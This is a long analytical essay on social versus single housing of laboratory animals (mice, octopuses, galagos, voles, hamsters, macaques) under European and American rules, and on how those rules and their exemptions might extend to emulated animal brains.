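The German Society of Laboratory Animal Science disagrees with the European rule that male mice, like females, should normally live in groups. Mallien and colleagues quote its advice that males past a certain age, which depends on the strain, are better off alone than with other males, even if none has been bitten. The society adds that males kept alone should still see, hear and smell other mice.

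The German society is right that a mouse can be stressed without being wounded, but the four-laboratory trial does not support separating all mature males in advance. It better supports starting with littermates and separating those that fight. A laboratory that treated male mice as naturally solitary could legally house them alone without the sensory contact that even the society recommends.

Researchers are now studying how much male mice housed alone benefit from sensing their neighbours. In her project, Emma Robinson hypothesises that mature males do best in separate cages where they can smell and hear each other (NC3Rs, *Do male mice prefer to live on their own?*). A Swiss project is developing a connector that lets mice in separately ventilated cages see, hear and smell their neighbours (Swiss 3RCC, *Alone or Together?*). It aims to test the current Swiss severity grades, which rate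 housing a male alone as grade 3, the most severe, if he has no such contact and grade 1 if he does.

### Octopuses

The new European rule's requirements for an octopus depend on whether its species lives in groups or alone, which is unknown for many species. *Cephalopods in neuroscience*, guidance written before the rule, advises keeping the common octopus separately and squid in groups. It describes nautiluses as primarily solitary but says they may live together at low density.

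*Octopus laqueus*, a small species from Okinawa and the wider Indo-Pacific, is harder to classify. Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues often found individuals within a few metres of each other (*Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, 2020). They also kept more than 100 in shared open tanks in the laboratory, and only a few escaped or disappeared. Many other octopus species fight or eat each other when housed together.

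The researchers then tested whether these octopuses wanted company or only tolerated it. They placed groups in tanks with clay pots for dens, and each morning counted how many octopuses were sharing. If six octopuses each picked one of six pots at random, the probability that all would be alone is 6!/6⁶, or 1.5 per cent. The octopuses were all in separate places on 9 of 25 days, or 36 per cent, so they were clearly avoiding each other, though not very strictly.

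Males shared much less than females. If the octopuses chose at random, an average of 3.6 out of six would share on any day. In all-female tanks the average was 2.7, which was not significantly below chance. In all-male tanks, one of which held only five animals, it was 0.6.

When six octopuses had only two pots, five of them usually shared and one stayed outside. Edsinger and colleagues explain both results with a model that gives each arrangement a cost:

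H = μn₀ + Uσ

Here n₀ is the number of octopuses outside the pots, and σ is the number of pairs sharing a pot. The constant μ measures how strongly the octopuses avoid the open. U measures how strongly they avoid each other, so it is zero if they are indifferent to company and negative if they are attracted to it. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−H) times the number of ways the octopuses can form it.

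The five octopuses shared two pots mainly because they had nowhere else to hide, but an observer might have mistaken their need for shelter as a wish for company. A choice test can lead to the same mistake with any animal if it puts the only nest or food next to a companion.

The experiments used few animals, had only two tanks per arrangement, and did not measure stress. They show that *Octopus laqueus* can live in groups, but not that it benefits from doing so. A laboratory could therefore reasonably house females together with a den each, and should be more careful with males.

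The European Commission sets the same tank sizes for the whole octopus family. An octopus with a 15-centimetre body needs 2,600 square centimetres of water surface, and each additional one in the tank needs 700. The separate duty to respect solitary habits should prevent laboratories from keeping common octopuses together, even though the tank sizes could be read as permitting it. Laboratories must also limit how much newly hatched octopuses and squid see of each other, whereas the law requires sensory contact for a macaque living alone.

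American laboratories have had less guidance. When Edsinger and colleagues did their work, neither the Animal Welfare Act nor the *Guide* covered octopuses.

### Primates that forage alone

Some primates spend most of their waking hours alone but still have social ties. Galagos, small African primates also known as bushbabies, forage alone at night, but many sleep in groups during the day. Adult orangutans mostly travel alone, but a young orangutan stays with its mother for years. A field researcher who recorded only feeding would miss these ties and classify both galagos and orangutans as solitary.

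The American duty to address social needs covers only primates that live in groups in nature, and the regulation does not specify whether sharing a nest counts as living in a group. If nest sharing does not count, a galago housed alone would qualify for special attention only if it could not see and hear other primates or met another of the regulation's conditions.

The European annex sets no enclosure sizes for galagos or orangutans. Its general rule that infant primates stay with their mothers for 6 to 12 months, depending on the species, would give an orangutan little protection, because it depends on its mother much longer. The Directive bans nearly all research on great apes, so these gaps rarely affect orangutans in practice.

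Some evidence suggests that company can be stressful for such species. *Effects of social isolation on glucocorticoid regulation* (2012), a review, reports that cortisol rises when solitary mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar, live together. But wild females often share sleeping holes, so a rise in cortisol in a shared cage does not show that they would be better off always alone. They may need a shared place to sleep, with enough space to feed apart.

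There is much less evidence on housing solitary primates than on housing macaques. It does not support forcing them to share a cage all day or assuming they have no social needs. Separate feeding areas connected to a shared nest would be closer to how a galago lives than either of the usual options, a single cage or a pair cage.

### Prairie voles and meadow voles

A housing rule has to account for each species' biology, because even closely related species can differ in social behavior. Of two related American rodents, prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, but meadow voles do not, and female meadow voles defend their own territories in summer.

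Researchers often use prairie voles to study loneliness. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, they typically house some with a same-sex sibling and others alone for four to eight weeks. *Effects of short-term isolation on social behaviors in prairie voles* summarises research showing that voles kept alone explore less and show more signs of helplessness and loss of pleasure. Their heart and immune functions also change. They seek out other voles more, but groom and huddle with unfamiliar ones less.

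Most of this research calls the treatment "isolation", but it may be closer to single housing. In *Post-weaning Social Isolation in Male and Female Prairie Voles*, for example, 20 voles lived alone for six weeks in the same room as 20 that lived in pairs, so the single voles may have seen, heard and smelled the others. If voles housed this way suffer, sensory contact alone is not enough for this species.

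The clearest comparison of how related voles respond to separation is between prairie voles and montane voles, another species that forms no lasting pairs. The 2012 review reports that prairie vole pups react to isolation much more strongly than montane vole pups. This cannot simply be grief for a lost partner, because it appears long before the animals choose mates. The difference supports setting different rules for different species, although a pup's reaction is weak evidence about what an adult needs.

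Meadow voles live alone for part of the year but share nests in winter, and laboratories can bring out this social behaviour by shortening the hours of light. *Affiliation, Aggression, and Selectivity of Peer Relationships in Meadow and Prairie Voles* reports that, among females housed with a companion under short days, prairie voles were much more aggressive towards strangers than meadow voles were. A strong bond with one companion can therefore come with hostility to others, so a laboratory cannot assume that a social animal will accept any cage-mate.

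An earlier study found that meadow voles were more aggressive than prairie voles. But its animals had lived alone for two weeks or three months before the test, compared with at most a week in the newer work. Time alone changes how prairie voles behave, so the difference in housing may partly explain the opposite results. Researchers who keep animals alone because the species is supposedly aggressive may be making them more aggressive.

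A meadow vole's need for company thus depends on the season, a mouse's partly on its sex, and a hamster's on its age and early companions. European law already makes a few such distinctions. Its limit on keeping cats alone exempts females from the last two weeks of pregnancy until their kittens are four weeks old, and it lets great tits live in single-sex groups or as one male and one female. Similar rules for male mice or hamsters would be more useful than deciding whether the whole species is solitary.

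### Isolation and unwanted company

A laboratory that does not know whether an animal is solitary might mistakenly isolate it when it needs company, or force company on it when it does not.

For solitary species, a single night of unwanted company can be deadly. An adult hamster may kill a stranger, and a common octopus may eat one. The risk is much lower among carefully introduced macaques, few of which seriously injured each other in Reinhardt's trials. A blanket duty to provide companions would be worse for solitary species than no duty.

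Isolation usually harms animals more slowly than fighting does, and the harm is easier to miss. A prairie vole that has lost interest in its surroundings has no wound for a keeper to notice. If the isolation began in infancy, as in Harlow's experiments, some of the damage may remain after the animal gets a companion. Staff can separate a bad pair as soon as they notice fighting, but a laboratory that has classified a species as solitary has no reason to check whether an animal would do better with company.

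This difference is a good reason to try company first where the evidence is mixed and staff can limit the danger, for example with young littermates. Staff would still need to separate the animals before one is bleeding. The mood tests on male mice suggest that animals can suffer from company without a visible injury, so keepers would also need to watch for an animal that always hides, eats last or sleeps alone.

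## 2014 to 2026: extending animal protection to emulated animals

The housing rules cover only living animals, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect an emulated macaque. How soon they need to decide depends on how close researchers are to building one.

### How far emulation has come

By December 2026 nobody was close to emulating a mammal, but researchers were running models of a fruit fly's whole central nervous system. The table combines the September 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues with later work on flies.

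| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most advanced models | Social behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All of it, in several individuals | 136 neurons and a virtual body that crawls towards a chemical | None reported |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but tracing unfinished in 2025 | Partial circuits, one with a body that swims to hold its position | None reported |
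| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Whole central nervous system and a body that walks and flies | Chasing another simulated fly |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | About 0.2 per cent of the brain | Pieces of cortex | None reported |

Research on the roundworm shows that a wiring diagram leaves out much of how a nervous system works. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet BAAIWorm, a leading model from 2024, includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. In another study, researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently than would be expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

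Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons at once in larval zebrafish. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, published in September 2026, also announced a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same fish. But larvae start gathering in groups only at nine or ten days old, and researchers usually make whole-brain recordings at five or six days, so even a perfect emulation of a fish at that age could not be used to study its need for company.

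The fruit fly is the most advanced case. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the review, and his colleagues contains about 127,400 neurons. This is 91 per cent of the 139,255 in the brain map it uses, which narrowly passes the review's threshold for a whole brain. The researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent were correct. However, the model has no body, its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signalling that changes a brain's overall state.

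In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly by connecting a brain model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the company's figures as over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

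Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a roundworm's wiring could steer a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes this as a warning that deep learning can produce lifelike movement even from the wrong animal's brain. A virtual fly that walks convincingly may therefore not be an emulation of a fly.

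Newer models can use better maps. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes that system as made up of local circuits that coordinate behaviour together. A complete map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September.

At a neuroscience conference in November, researchers presented a model that links the wiring to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of its sensory bristles. 许 (2026) writes in the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that when the virtual fly turned, a group of its neurons behaved much as they do in a living fly. Activating those neurons also made it turn.

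That month, *The cyborg fly* (2026) connected the whole central nervous systems of a female and a male fly to virtual bodies that could walk, fly, see and taste. Reflexes still worked when the researchers replaced the body's actuators with engineered ones, but coordinated movement needed added stand-ins.

None of this work tests whether an emulated fly needs company. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a simulated fly that used a model of the visual system, based on real wiring, to chase another fly. This tested sight and steering. Another model, by Cowley and colleagues, uses what a courting male sees to predict how he moves and sings. The researchers trained it on the behaviour of 459 pairs of flies, so it is closer to an ordinary simulation than to an emulation.

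A better test would be to run one emulated fly alone and another with a companion, and see whether isolation makes the first more aggressive and disrupts its sleep, as it does in living flies. A model without the slow chemical changes behind these effects would probably fail.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of cortex, and projects under way in 2025 aimed for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing images of a whole mouse brain would take about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). Running a simple model of it would need far less, perhaps one or two terabytes of memory. The main obstacle is therefore a lack of data about the mouse, which faster computers alone would not solve.

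### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Under the principle of analogy that Sandberg proposed in 2014, an emulation gets the benefit of the doubt about its mental life. An experiment too painful to do on a living mouse would then normally be too painful to do on an emulated one.

His main reason is that an emulation copies the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. If pain depends on how a mouse's brain processes signals, software that processes them the same way might also produce pain. He doesn't claim to know that it would, but he said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people should follow a "better safe than sorry" strategy.

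In his paper, Sandberg also makes an argument about the experimenter's motives. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, he writes, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one's. This would count against tormenting an emulation even if it felt nothing. The argument is less useful for judging isolation in a laboratory, because a scientist who leaves an emulated macaque running alone overnight may simply not have thought about it.

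The principle does not protect all software that resembles a brain. Sandberg recalled switching off his office computer and realising that he had deleted a simulated neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. By analogy, an emulated worm deserves only whatever consideration a living worm does.

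Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. *Can software suffer?* (2014), his publisher's summary of the paper, also raises the questions of how to guarantee emulations a good quality of life and when researchers may shut them down. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces one of his talks, calls for a "virtual lab animal ethics".

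Leaving pain out of an emulation would work for an experiment on balance, but not for one that tests painkillers. Removing an emulated macaque's need for company would be even harder to justify scientifically, because so much of a macaque's behaviour depends on other macaques.

Sandberg thinks that destroying an emulation and restoring it from a backup might be only a partial death, because the emulation loses just the memories it has formed since the backup. But if it was in distress after the backup was made, that distress still happened, even though the restored emulation wouldn't remember it.

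### Objections to the principle

#### Consciousness may depend on biology

Mandelbaum objects that consciousness may depend on the brain's specific hardware, in which case emulated animals would have no experiences to protect. One reply, which Chomanski quotes from Tyler Bancroft, is that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so a computer could in principle simulate their activity to any level of precision. But an accurate simulation of a storm does not get anything wet, and this reply likewise shows only that software might copy what a brain does, not that it would feel anything.

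Reducing Suffering's *Which computations do I care about* extends the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose that while you were unconscious, somebody replaced your neurons with artificial ones that did the same job. You would not be able to tell the difference when you woke, so the original material seems not to matter.

The weakness of the example is that it assumes the new neurons send the same signals, so you would report feeling the same whether or not you did. It also assumes that the replacements do everything a neuron does, whereas Shiu's model gives every neuron the same simple electrical properties. The example therefore makes a stronger case for a very detailed future emulation than for anything running in 2026.

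Sandberg's principle needs only a real chance that Mandelbaum is wrong, so nobody has to refute him. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar argument about Emma, a hypothetical AI whose interests seem comparable to a human's. It suggests that it would be reasonable to give her at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to deny her even a 1 per cent chance of having interests comparable to an ordinary human's. These figures are judgements, and they would be hard to defend for a virtual fly.

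#### Part of the brain may be missing

A partial emulation might lack whatever produces suffering. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) responded to a craze for using the new male fly map to make virtual flies play video games or trade cryptocurrency. Some observers worried that the flies were being tormented. Mineault explained that the map records how many connections neurons have, but not the connections' exact strengths or delays, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber had learned one track and made little use of what it saw.

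He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points support the first claim well, but they support the second only if consciousness requires the details that these models leave out, and nobody knows whether it does.

This objection is particularly strong for loneliness. Much of the evidence on caged monkeys concerns stress hormones and lasting changes in mood, but current models mostly omit hormones and other chemicals that alter the brain's state. An emulated macaque without these chemicals might rock back and forth without being in the condition that makes a living macaque rock.

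But an emulation with missing parts might still suffer. Sandberg warned that flawed early scans of human brains might create brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. An animal emulation could likewise have the circuits for distress but lack those that calm the animal when a companion arrives. Developers therefore can't assume that suffering decreases in proportion to how much of the brain is missing.

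#### Caution has costs

Emulations could replace living laboratory animals, so rules that discourage using emulations might prolong experiments on animals that almost certainly can suffer. In *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, a 2026 forum post about Eon's fly, Braathen thought that sparing billions of laboratory flies would be a "huge animal welfare win". After reading the company's technical account, he doubted that it had copied the whole brain.

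The strength of this objection depends on how many copies researchers run. Suppose an emulated mouse has a probability *p* of suffering as much as a living mouse would in the same experiment. Running it *N* times produces an expected *pN* mice's worth of suffering, compared with 1 for a living mouse. If *p* is 1 per cent, the emulation causes less expected suffering than the living mouse below 100 runs and more above 100. Copying software takes little effort, so a laboratory could easily pass that number.

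In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg said that researchers need accurate simulations before they can test on virtual animals, and that making those simulations will probably require tests on real ones.

The downside of caution also depends on the rule. A ban on emulating animals would remove any chance of using emulations to save animals' lives. Requiring researchers to avoid needless distress would sacrifice much less of that benefit, and might only mean pausing a run when nobody is using it.

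### Why an emulation is not an "animal" in law

The American Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and any other warm-blooded animal, live or dead, that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is being used for research, for exhibition or as a pet. It excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* if they were bred for research. It also excludes farm animals used for food or in agricultural research, but not those used in biomedical experiments.

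Software that reproduces a macaque's brain is not a monkey or a warm-blooded animal, even if it models body temperature. The Act lets the Secretary add species, but only warm-blooded ones. If USDA interpreted "animal" to include emulations, a court would not have to accept that interpretation now that *Chevron* deference is gone. Protecting emulations would almost certainly require Congress to amend the Act.

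The European Directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods. It includes larvae once they can feed independently, and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. It covers laboratory mice and rats, which makes it much broader than the American Act, but it also requires a living animal. The European Commission can update the annexes, but only the Parliament and the Council can change which animals the Directive covers.

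Both laws could still apply while researchers make an emulation. Recording the brain activity of a living macaque would be an ordinary regulated experiment. The laws would protect only the living animal, not the resulting software.

The European Directive requires laboratories to use, wherever possible, a scientifically satisfactory method that does not involve live animals. An accurate emulation would qualify, so a laboratory might have to replace its protected macaques with unprotected emulations.

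Neither law covers living roundworms or fruit flies, so extending each law to emulations of the species it already protects would not affect any of the fly models running in 2026. The first emulated mammal may well be a mouse, and an American law drafted this way would probably exclude it too.

### Chomanski's alternative

Chomanski argues that whether people may create emulations depends on how far others can be trusted with power over those emulations. In one example, a genie offers to save stray kittens and puppies that would otherwise die before they could feel anything, and to place them with families. Accepting would be right if everyone treated animals justly and wrong if everyone enjoyed hurting them. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions make it in people's interest to behave well.

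He doubts that extending the Animal Welfare Act would achieve this. The Act already leaves out the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and lawmakers might exclude some emulations in the same way. He cites scholars who find that the government enforces the Act poorly, and one who argues that it harms animals. He is also sceptical of review boards like those for research on human subjects, because there is little solid evidence that those boards protect people.

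Chomanski prefers to have competing companies protect humanlike emulations. The emulations could earn money, pay a company to protect them and switch to another if it did a poor job. Emulated animals could not sign contracts or say what they wanted, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. This would give outsiders a financial reason to look for mistreatment.

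His criticism of the Act is partly right. The exclusion of mice is a serious problem for emulations, and the limited inspections since 2019 support his concern about enforcement. But Congress could write a definition that covers emulations of all vertebrates, and the European Directive shows that a law can include mice. Weak enforcement is a reason to improve the law or add to it, and does not show that emulations would be better off without it.

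Private lawsuits would be hard to bring because American courts require plaintiffs to show an injury, which animal protection groups have repeatedly struggled to do. Congress could get around this with a law modeled on the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep a share of the money recovered. It would first have to define mistreatment of an emulation and make it illegal. Chomanski's proposal could therefore replace government inspectors, but it would still need a law that sets standards.

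Plaintiffs would also need evidence. Marc Jurnove had seen the caged primates he sued over, but nobody outside a company would see an emulated macaque on its servers unless the law required the company to keep records and disclose them. Even a successful lawsuit might not help the emulation, since the cheapest way for a company to stop mistreating it would be to delete it.

Chomanski acknowledges that people who profit from finding abuse would have an interest in abuse continuing. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to developers might help prevent abuse, since they would lose money on every successful claim. He has no solution to the problem that countries might compete for research by narrowing their definitions of abuse.

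Private lawsuits would work better alongside a statute than in place of one. The statute would define which emulations it covers and their keepers' duties to them, and the lawsuits would make enforcement less dependent on government inspectors.

More recent work has mostly concerned AI in general. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites several writers, including Jonathan Birch and Leonard Dung, for the view that people should consider possible harms to an AI if it is a serious candidate for moral status, even before anyone knows whether it qualifies. This view would support protecting a detailed emulation of a macaque, but it does not specify how accurate a model must be to be a serious candidate. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, but deliberately left ethics and consciousness out of their review. If a law adopted their requirements,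 developers would know which models it covered, but they might also have a reason to stop just short of the required percentage of neurons.

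## Applying the housing rules and their exemptions to emulated animals

No law or guideline sets out how to house an emulated animal. Chomanski considers extending the Animal Welfare Act to emulations, but does not discuss what its housing rules would then require. Anyone who wants an answer has to infer it from laws and experiments that concern living animals.

The inference also depends on the assumption that an emulation has the same social needs as the animal it copies. Sandberg's principle of analogy supports this assumption. If it is wrong, a rule that gives an emulated macaque a companion wastes some computing time.

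### The parts of the rule

The European clause on social housing, in Annex III of the Directive (*Requirements for establishments and for the care and accommodation of animals*), is a better starting point than the American one because it is more specific. The American regulation adds fixed intervals for reviewing exemptions. The table applies each part of these rules to a rhesus macaque and a Syrian hamster. The entries in the two right-hand columns are inferences.

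| Part of the rule | Emulated rhesus macaque | Emulated Syrian hamster |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Social, like the macaque that researchers scanned | Solitary as an adult |
| Compatible companion | Ideally an emulation of its former cage-mate | None, unless it has accepted one |
| Stability | Companions run, pause and restart together | No newcomers in its space |
| Kind of contact | Touch as well as sight, sound and smell | Only contact that it can avoid |
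| Shortest period | Limits the time it spends alone | Limits any company the experiment imposes |
| Review | Frequent while it is alone | Frequent while it shares a space |

The company an animal needs depends on its sex, age and upbringing as well as its species. The European Union requires laboratories to keep a history file on each primate from birth, including information about its social life. A copy of that file should go with any emulation of the animal. Otherwise, a laboratory that downloaded an emulated macaque would not know whether it had grown up with its mother or which companions it had fought.

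Pausing emulated animals or restoring them from backups can disrupt a stable group in ways that do not arise with living animals. If staff pause and restart two emulated macaques together, neither should notice. If they pause only one, the other is left with a motionless body. Restoring one macaque from a three-month-old backup would also disrupt the pair, because only its companion would remember their last three months together. The annex requires staff to monitor any animal that rejoins a group, and they should also monitor a restored macaque.

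Emulated animals in two virtual rooms that exchange only pictures and sound would be singly housed, like animals in neighbouring cages that can see and hear each other but not touch. Social housing would require virtual bodies that can touch and groom each other and feel the contact.

USDA's minimum cage sizes don't carry over to emulated animals, but its clause on "innovative" enclosures does. That clause lets a committee approve an enclosure that doesn't meet the size requirements if the animals have enough volume and can behave as their species normally does. The regulation also requires several feeding sites when dominant primates eat with others. A developer could add feeding sites to a virtual enclosure at almost no cost, along with places where a low-ranking macaque can get out of sight.

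The rules' time periods are harder to apply because an emulation can run faster or slower than a living brain. At 100 times normal speed, the macaque could live through 30 days alone in 7.2 hours. The yearly review that American law requires would come once every 100 years of the animal's life, and the daily health check in the European annex once every 100 days. At a tenth of normal speed, a limit of 30 calendar days would stop an experiment after three days of the animal's life. Limits and review intervals should therefore be measured in emulated days, meaning days as the animal lives them.

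### Companions for an emulated macaque

An emulation of a different macaque comes closest to what the law means by a companion. An emulation of the scanned animal's cage-mate would be best, because staff would already know that the two animals got on, and the emulations should recognise each other.

The drawback is that researchers would have to scan the cage-mate too, and current methods of mapping a whole brain's wiring involve killing the animal and slicing its brain. A duty to provide a companion could therefore lead researchers to kill a second macaque. This would happen only once for each pair, because laboratories could share the files afterwards. Researchers who already plan to scan several macaques could choose ones that live together.

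Introducing strangers would still need care. Staff could introduce an emulated macaque to ten possible partners, restore it to the same saved state before each introduction, and keep the partner that suited it best. The macaque would remember only one of the ten introductions, though some might have involved fear or fighting. A rule should count all ten and require the gradual approach that careful laboratories use with living monkeys.

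A copy of the macaque would be available immediately, without another scan, but the two might not be compatible. The macaque has never met the copy, so it would presumably react as it would to a stranger. Living pairs do better if one animal has clearly become dominant before they share a cage. Two copies have the same size, age and temperament, which could prolong the contest for dominance, though nobody has tested this.

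A copy would also have the same problems as the original. If a disturbed macaque were housed with its copy, each would have only another disturbed animal to learn from, like the monkeys raised in isolation that Harlow and Suomi housed in pairs, and two animals might suffer instead of one.

The third option, a scripted companion, presumably can't suffer. The best argument for it is that an emulated macaque can respond only to what it senses. If the scripted companion groomed the macaque and reacted like a monkey, the macaque might get as much comfort as from a real companion.

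Substitutes for companions, such as videos, have not worked well for living adult animals. This is weak evidence against an interactive companion, because a video cannot groom or respond. But it might be much harder to script a companion that stays convincing for months than one that works for an hour.

Researchers could test this by starting three runs from the same saved state, with the emulated macaque alone in one, with a scripted companion in another and with a second emulation in the third. They could then compare how much it rocked, paced and bit itself, though the solitary run would have to be short. Starting every run from the same state would avoid the main weakness of the before-and-after trials on living macaques.

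A scripted companion should count as enrichment until it passes such a test. A laboratory should first look for a compatible second emulation and try a copy only if it cannot find one, with staff ready to separate the two.

### An emulated Syrian hamster

Fights between adult Syrian hamsters can be fatal, so the minimum social conditions for an emulated hamster would be almost the reverse of those for a macaque. The hamster would need its own space, with a nest and a food store, and a way to get away from any company.

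This protection matters more when animals can be copied cheaply. A laboratory could copy one emulated hamster a hundred times for only the cost of computing, and one shared virtual enclosure would be simpler to run than a hundred separate ones. But the safest way to keep hamsters together is to start with young littermates, and copies of an adult have not grown up together. If they kept the original's memories, each would remember the same nest as its own and see the others as strangers. They would presumably fight even though they were genetically identical.

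Some captive hamsters prefer company, so the rule should not forbid it. The European annex requires laboratories to give animals "a degree of control and choice over their environment". A developer could connect two hamsters' enclosures and give each hamster a retreat that only it can enter. Frequent visits would not prove that the hamsters enjoyed each other's company, because hamsters have also come to prefer places where they fought. Staff would also have to watch for chasing and biting.

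Emulation removes some causes of fighting. Virtual cages don't need cleaning, so familiar smells can stay, and staff can keep the virtual days long.

It is less clear whether a solitary hamster should be able to smell its neighbours. The annex requires sensory contact for social animals that live alone, but a hamster might find the smell of another adult threatening. An optional connection would let staff test this without exposing the hamster to the smell all the time.

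### Emulated male mice

Male mice are a harder case because the evidence conflicts. The European Union seems to recognise that some strains are more sociable than others, since the Directive's list of mild procedures includes short periods of solitary caging for adult mice "of sociable strains", but the list does not name those strains.

Emulation would remove part of the problem, because an emulated female would not become pregnant unless somebody modelled pregnancy. An emulated male could therefore live with females, as a wild male does, though the females would need places where he could not follow them. The same arrangement would help an emulated macaque whose only possible partner was of the opposite sex.

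If the experiment required males only, the best companion would be a brother that the mouse had lived with since weaning. Living males housed in such pairs showed little aggression. A copy would be a worse choice because a territorial male would see it as an unfamiliar adult rival. A male with no suitable companion could live alone where it could smell and hear other mice, as the German Society of Laboratory Animal Science recommends for living males.

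Researchers could run the same emulated male mouse alone, with his brother and with females, and compare the results under identical conditions. This would avoid the differences between laboratories that complicated the four-laboratory trial on living mice. But repeated runs of one mouse would provide evidence only about that mouse, so researchers would need emulations of many animals from several strains to write a rule for all males.

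### Which exemptions would survive

Many reasons for housing a living animal alone depend on its having a physical body in a physical cage. The table sorts the main reasons by whether and how they would apply to an emulation. These judgements are inferences about social species.

| | Reason for single housing | What changes with an emulation | Should it justify an exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its basis | Infection or quarantine | Nothing spreads unless somebody models it | No |
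| Loses its basis | Tethers and implants | Researchers can record directly from the software | No |
| Loses its basis | Urine collection | The program can keep a separate record for each animal | No |
| Loses its basis | Cage space | Virtual space is cheap | No |
| Remains | The experiment studies isolation | Nothing | Yes, for that phase only |
| Remains | Company would confound the result | Researchers can test the claim more easily | Only with evidence |
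| Remains | No compatible partner exists | Staff can pause the animal while they look | Briefly |
| New | Computing cost | A second emulation roughly doubles the work | Not by itself |
| New | Exact repetition of runs | Researchers can save and replay both animals | No |
| New | Incomplete social brain or body | The animal may not be able to perceive a companion | Only with evidence |

#### Reasons that lose their basis

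Infection was the most widely reported scientific reason for exemption from social housing in *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates*. In an emulated infection study, researchers could let the disease develop in one macaque and switch off transmission to its companion.

#### Reasons that remain

If an experiment is about isolation, the animal has to be alone for part of it. The exemption should cover only that part, and the committee would still have to decide whether the result was worth the distress.

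A scientist who says that company would confound her result could run the same saved macaque emulation with and without a companion and measure the difference. She might have a better case for an exemption if she wanted to check the emulation against records of a living macaque that was caged alone, because a fair comparison would require the emulation to be alone too. This would justify a short solitary run, but developers could avoid the problem by choosing records from macaques that lived in pairs. Otherwise the practice of caging macaques alone could carry over to emulations.

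The first emulated macaque will have no other emulation to live with except a copy of itself. A laboratory with a single living macaque has to keep it somewhere while looking for a partner, but it can store an emulation on a disk, where the emulation presumably experiences nothing. The lack of a partner is therefore a better reason to pause an emulation than to run it alone for a month.

#### New reasons

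Computing cost could be a serious obstacle at first. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model run on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. A macaque's brain is far larger than a mouse's cortex, so one emulation might need an entire supercomputer.

Even then, the computer could alternate between two brains, running each for a few milliseconds at a time, as long as it could store both. Each brain would run at about half speed, and neither macaque should notice. The experiment would take longer but would still be possible. Current rules don't accept a lack of space or staff as a ground for exemption, and a lack of computing power is much the same kind of reason.

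The need for exact repetition is a weaker argument for an exemption. A scientist may want to run the same emulated macaque many times, changing one thing each time. Unlike a living companion, an emulated one would behave the same way in every run if the program started from the same state and used the same random numbers. Its behaviour would change only if the experimental change affected it.

Repetition also multiplies any harm. A thousand solitary runs of 30 emulated days add up to about 82 emulated years of isolation. Applications under the European Directive must explain how the project avoids unjustified duplication. Repeating a run with nothing changed would add no information and should count as unjustified duplication.

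The last new reason concerns unfinished emulations. The developer of an early emulated macaque might argue that a companion would be pointless because the emulation lacks a complete loop from sensation to movement, like most of the virtual flies that Mineault examined. This is reasonable if the emulation also lacks the circuits that make solitude distressing. If those circuits work but its senses don't, the macaque is more like a monkey in Harlow's chamber than one in an ordinary single cage, and the developer should repair the emulation before running it for long.

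### A request to run a macaque alone for 30 days

Suppose a scientist has an emulation of an adult female rhesus macaque that grew up in a group. She wants to give it a memory test for one hour a day over 30 emulated days, and to keep it alone throughout. In her application she writes that a companion would distract the macaque and double the computing cost. She plans 20 runs from the same saved state at ten times normal speed. Each run would take three real days, and the runs would total 600 emulated days of solitude.

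#### Under the American wording

USDA's standards for primates apply "only to live nonhuman primates" unless they state otherwise. Suppose Congress extended the Animal Welfare Act to emulations and USDA removed the word "live" but changed nothing else.

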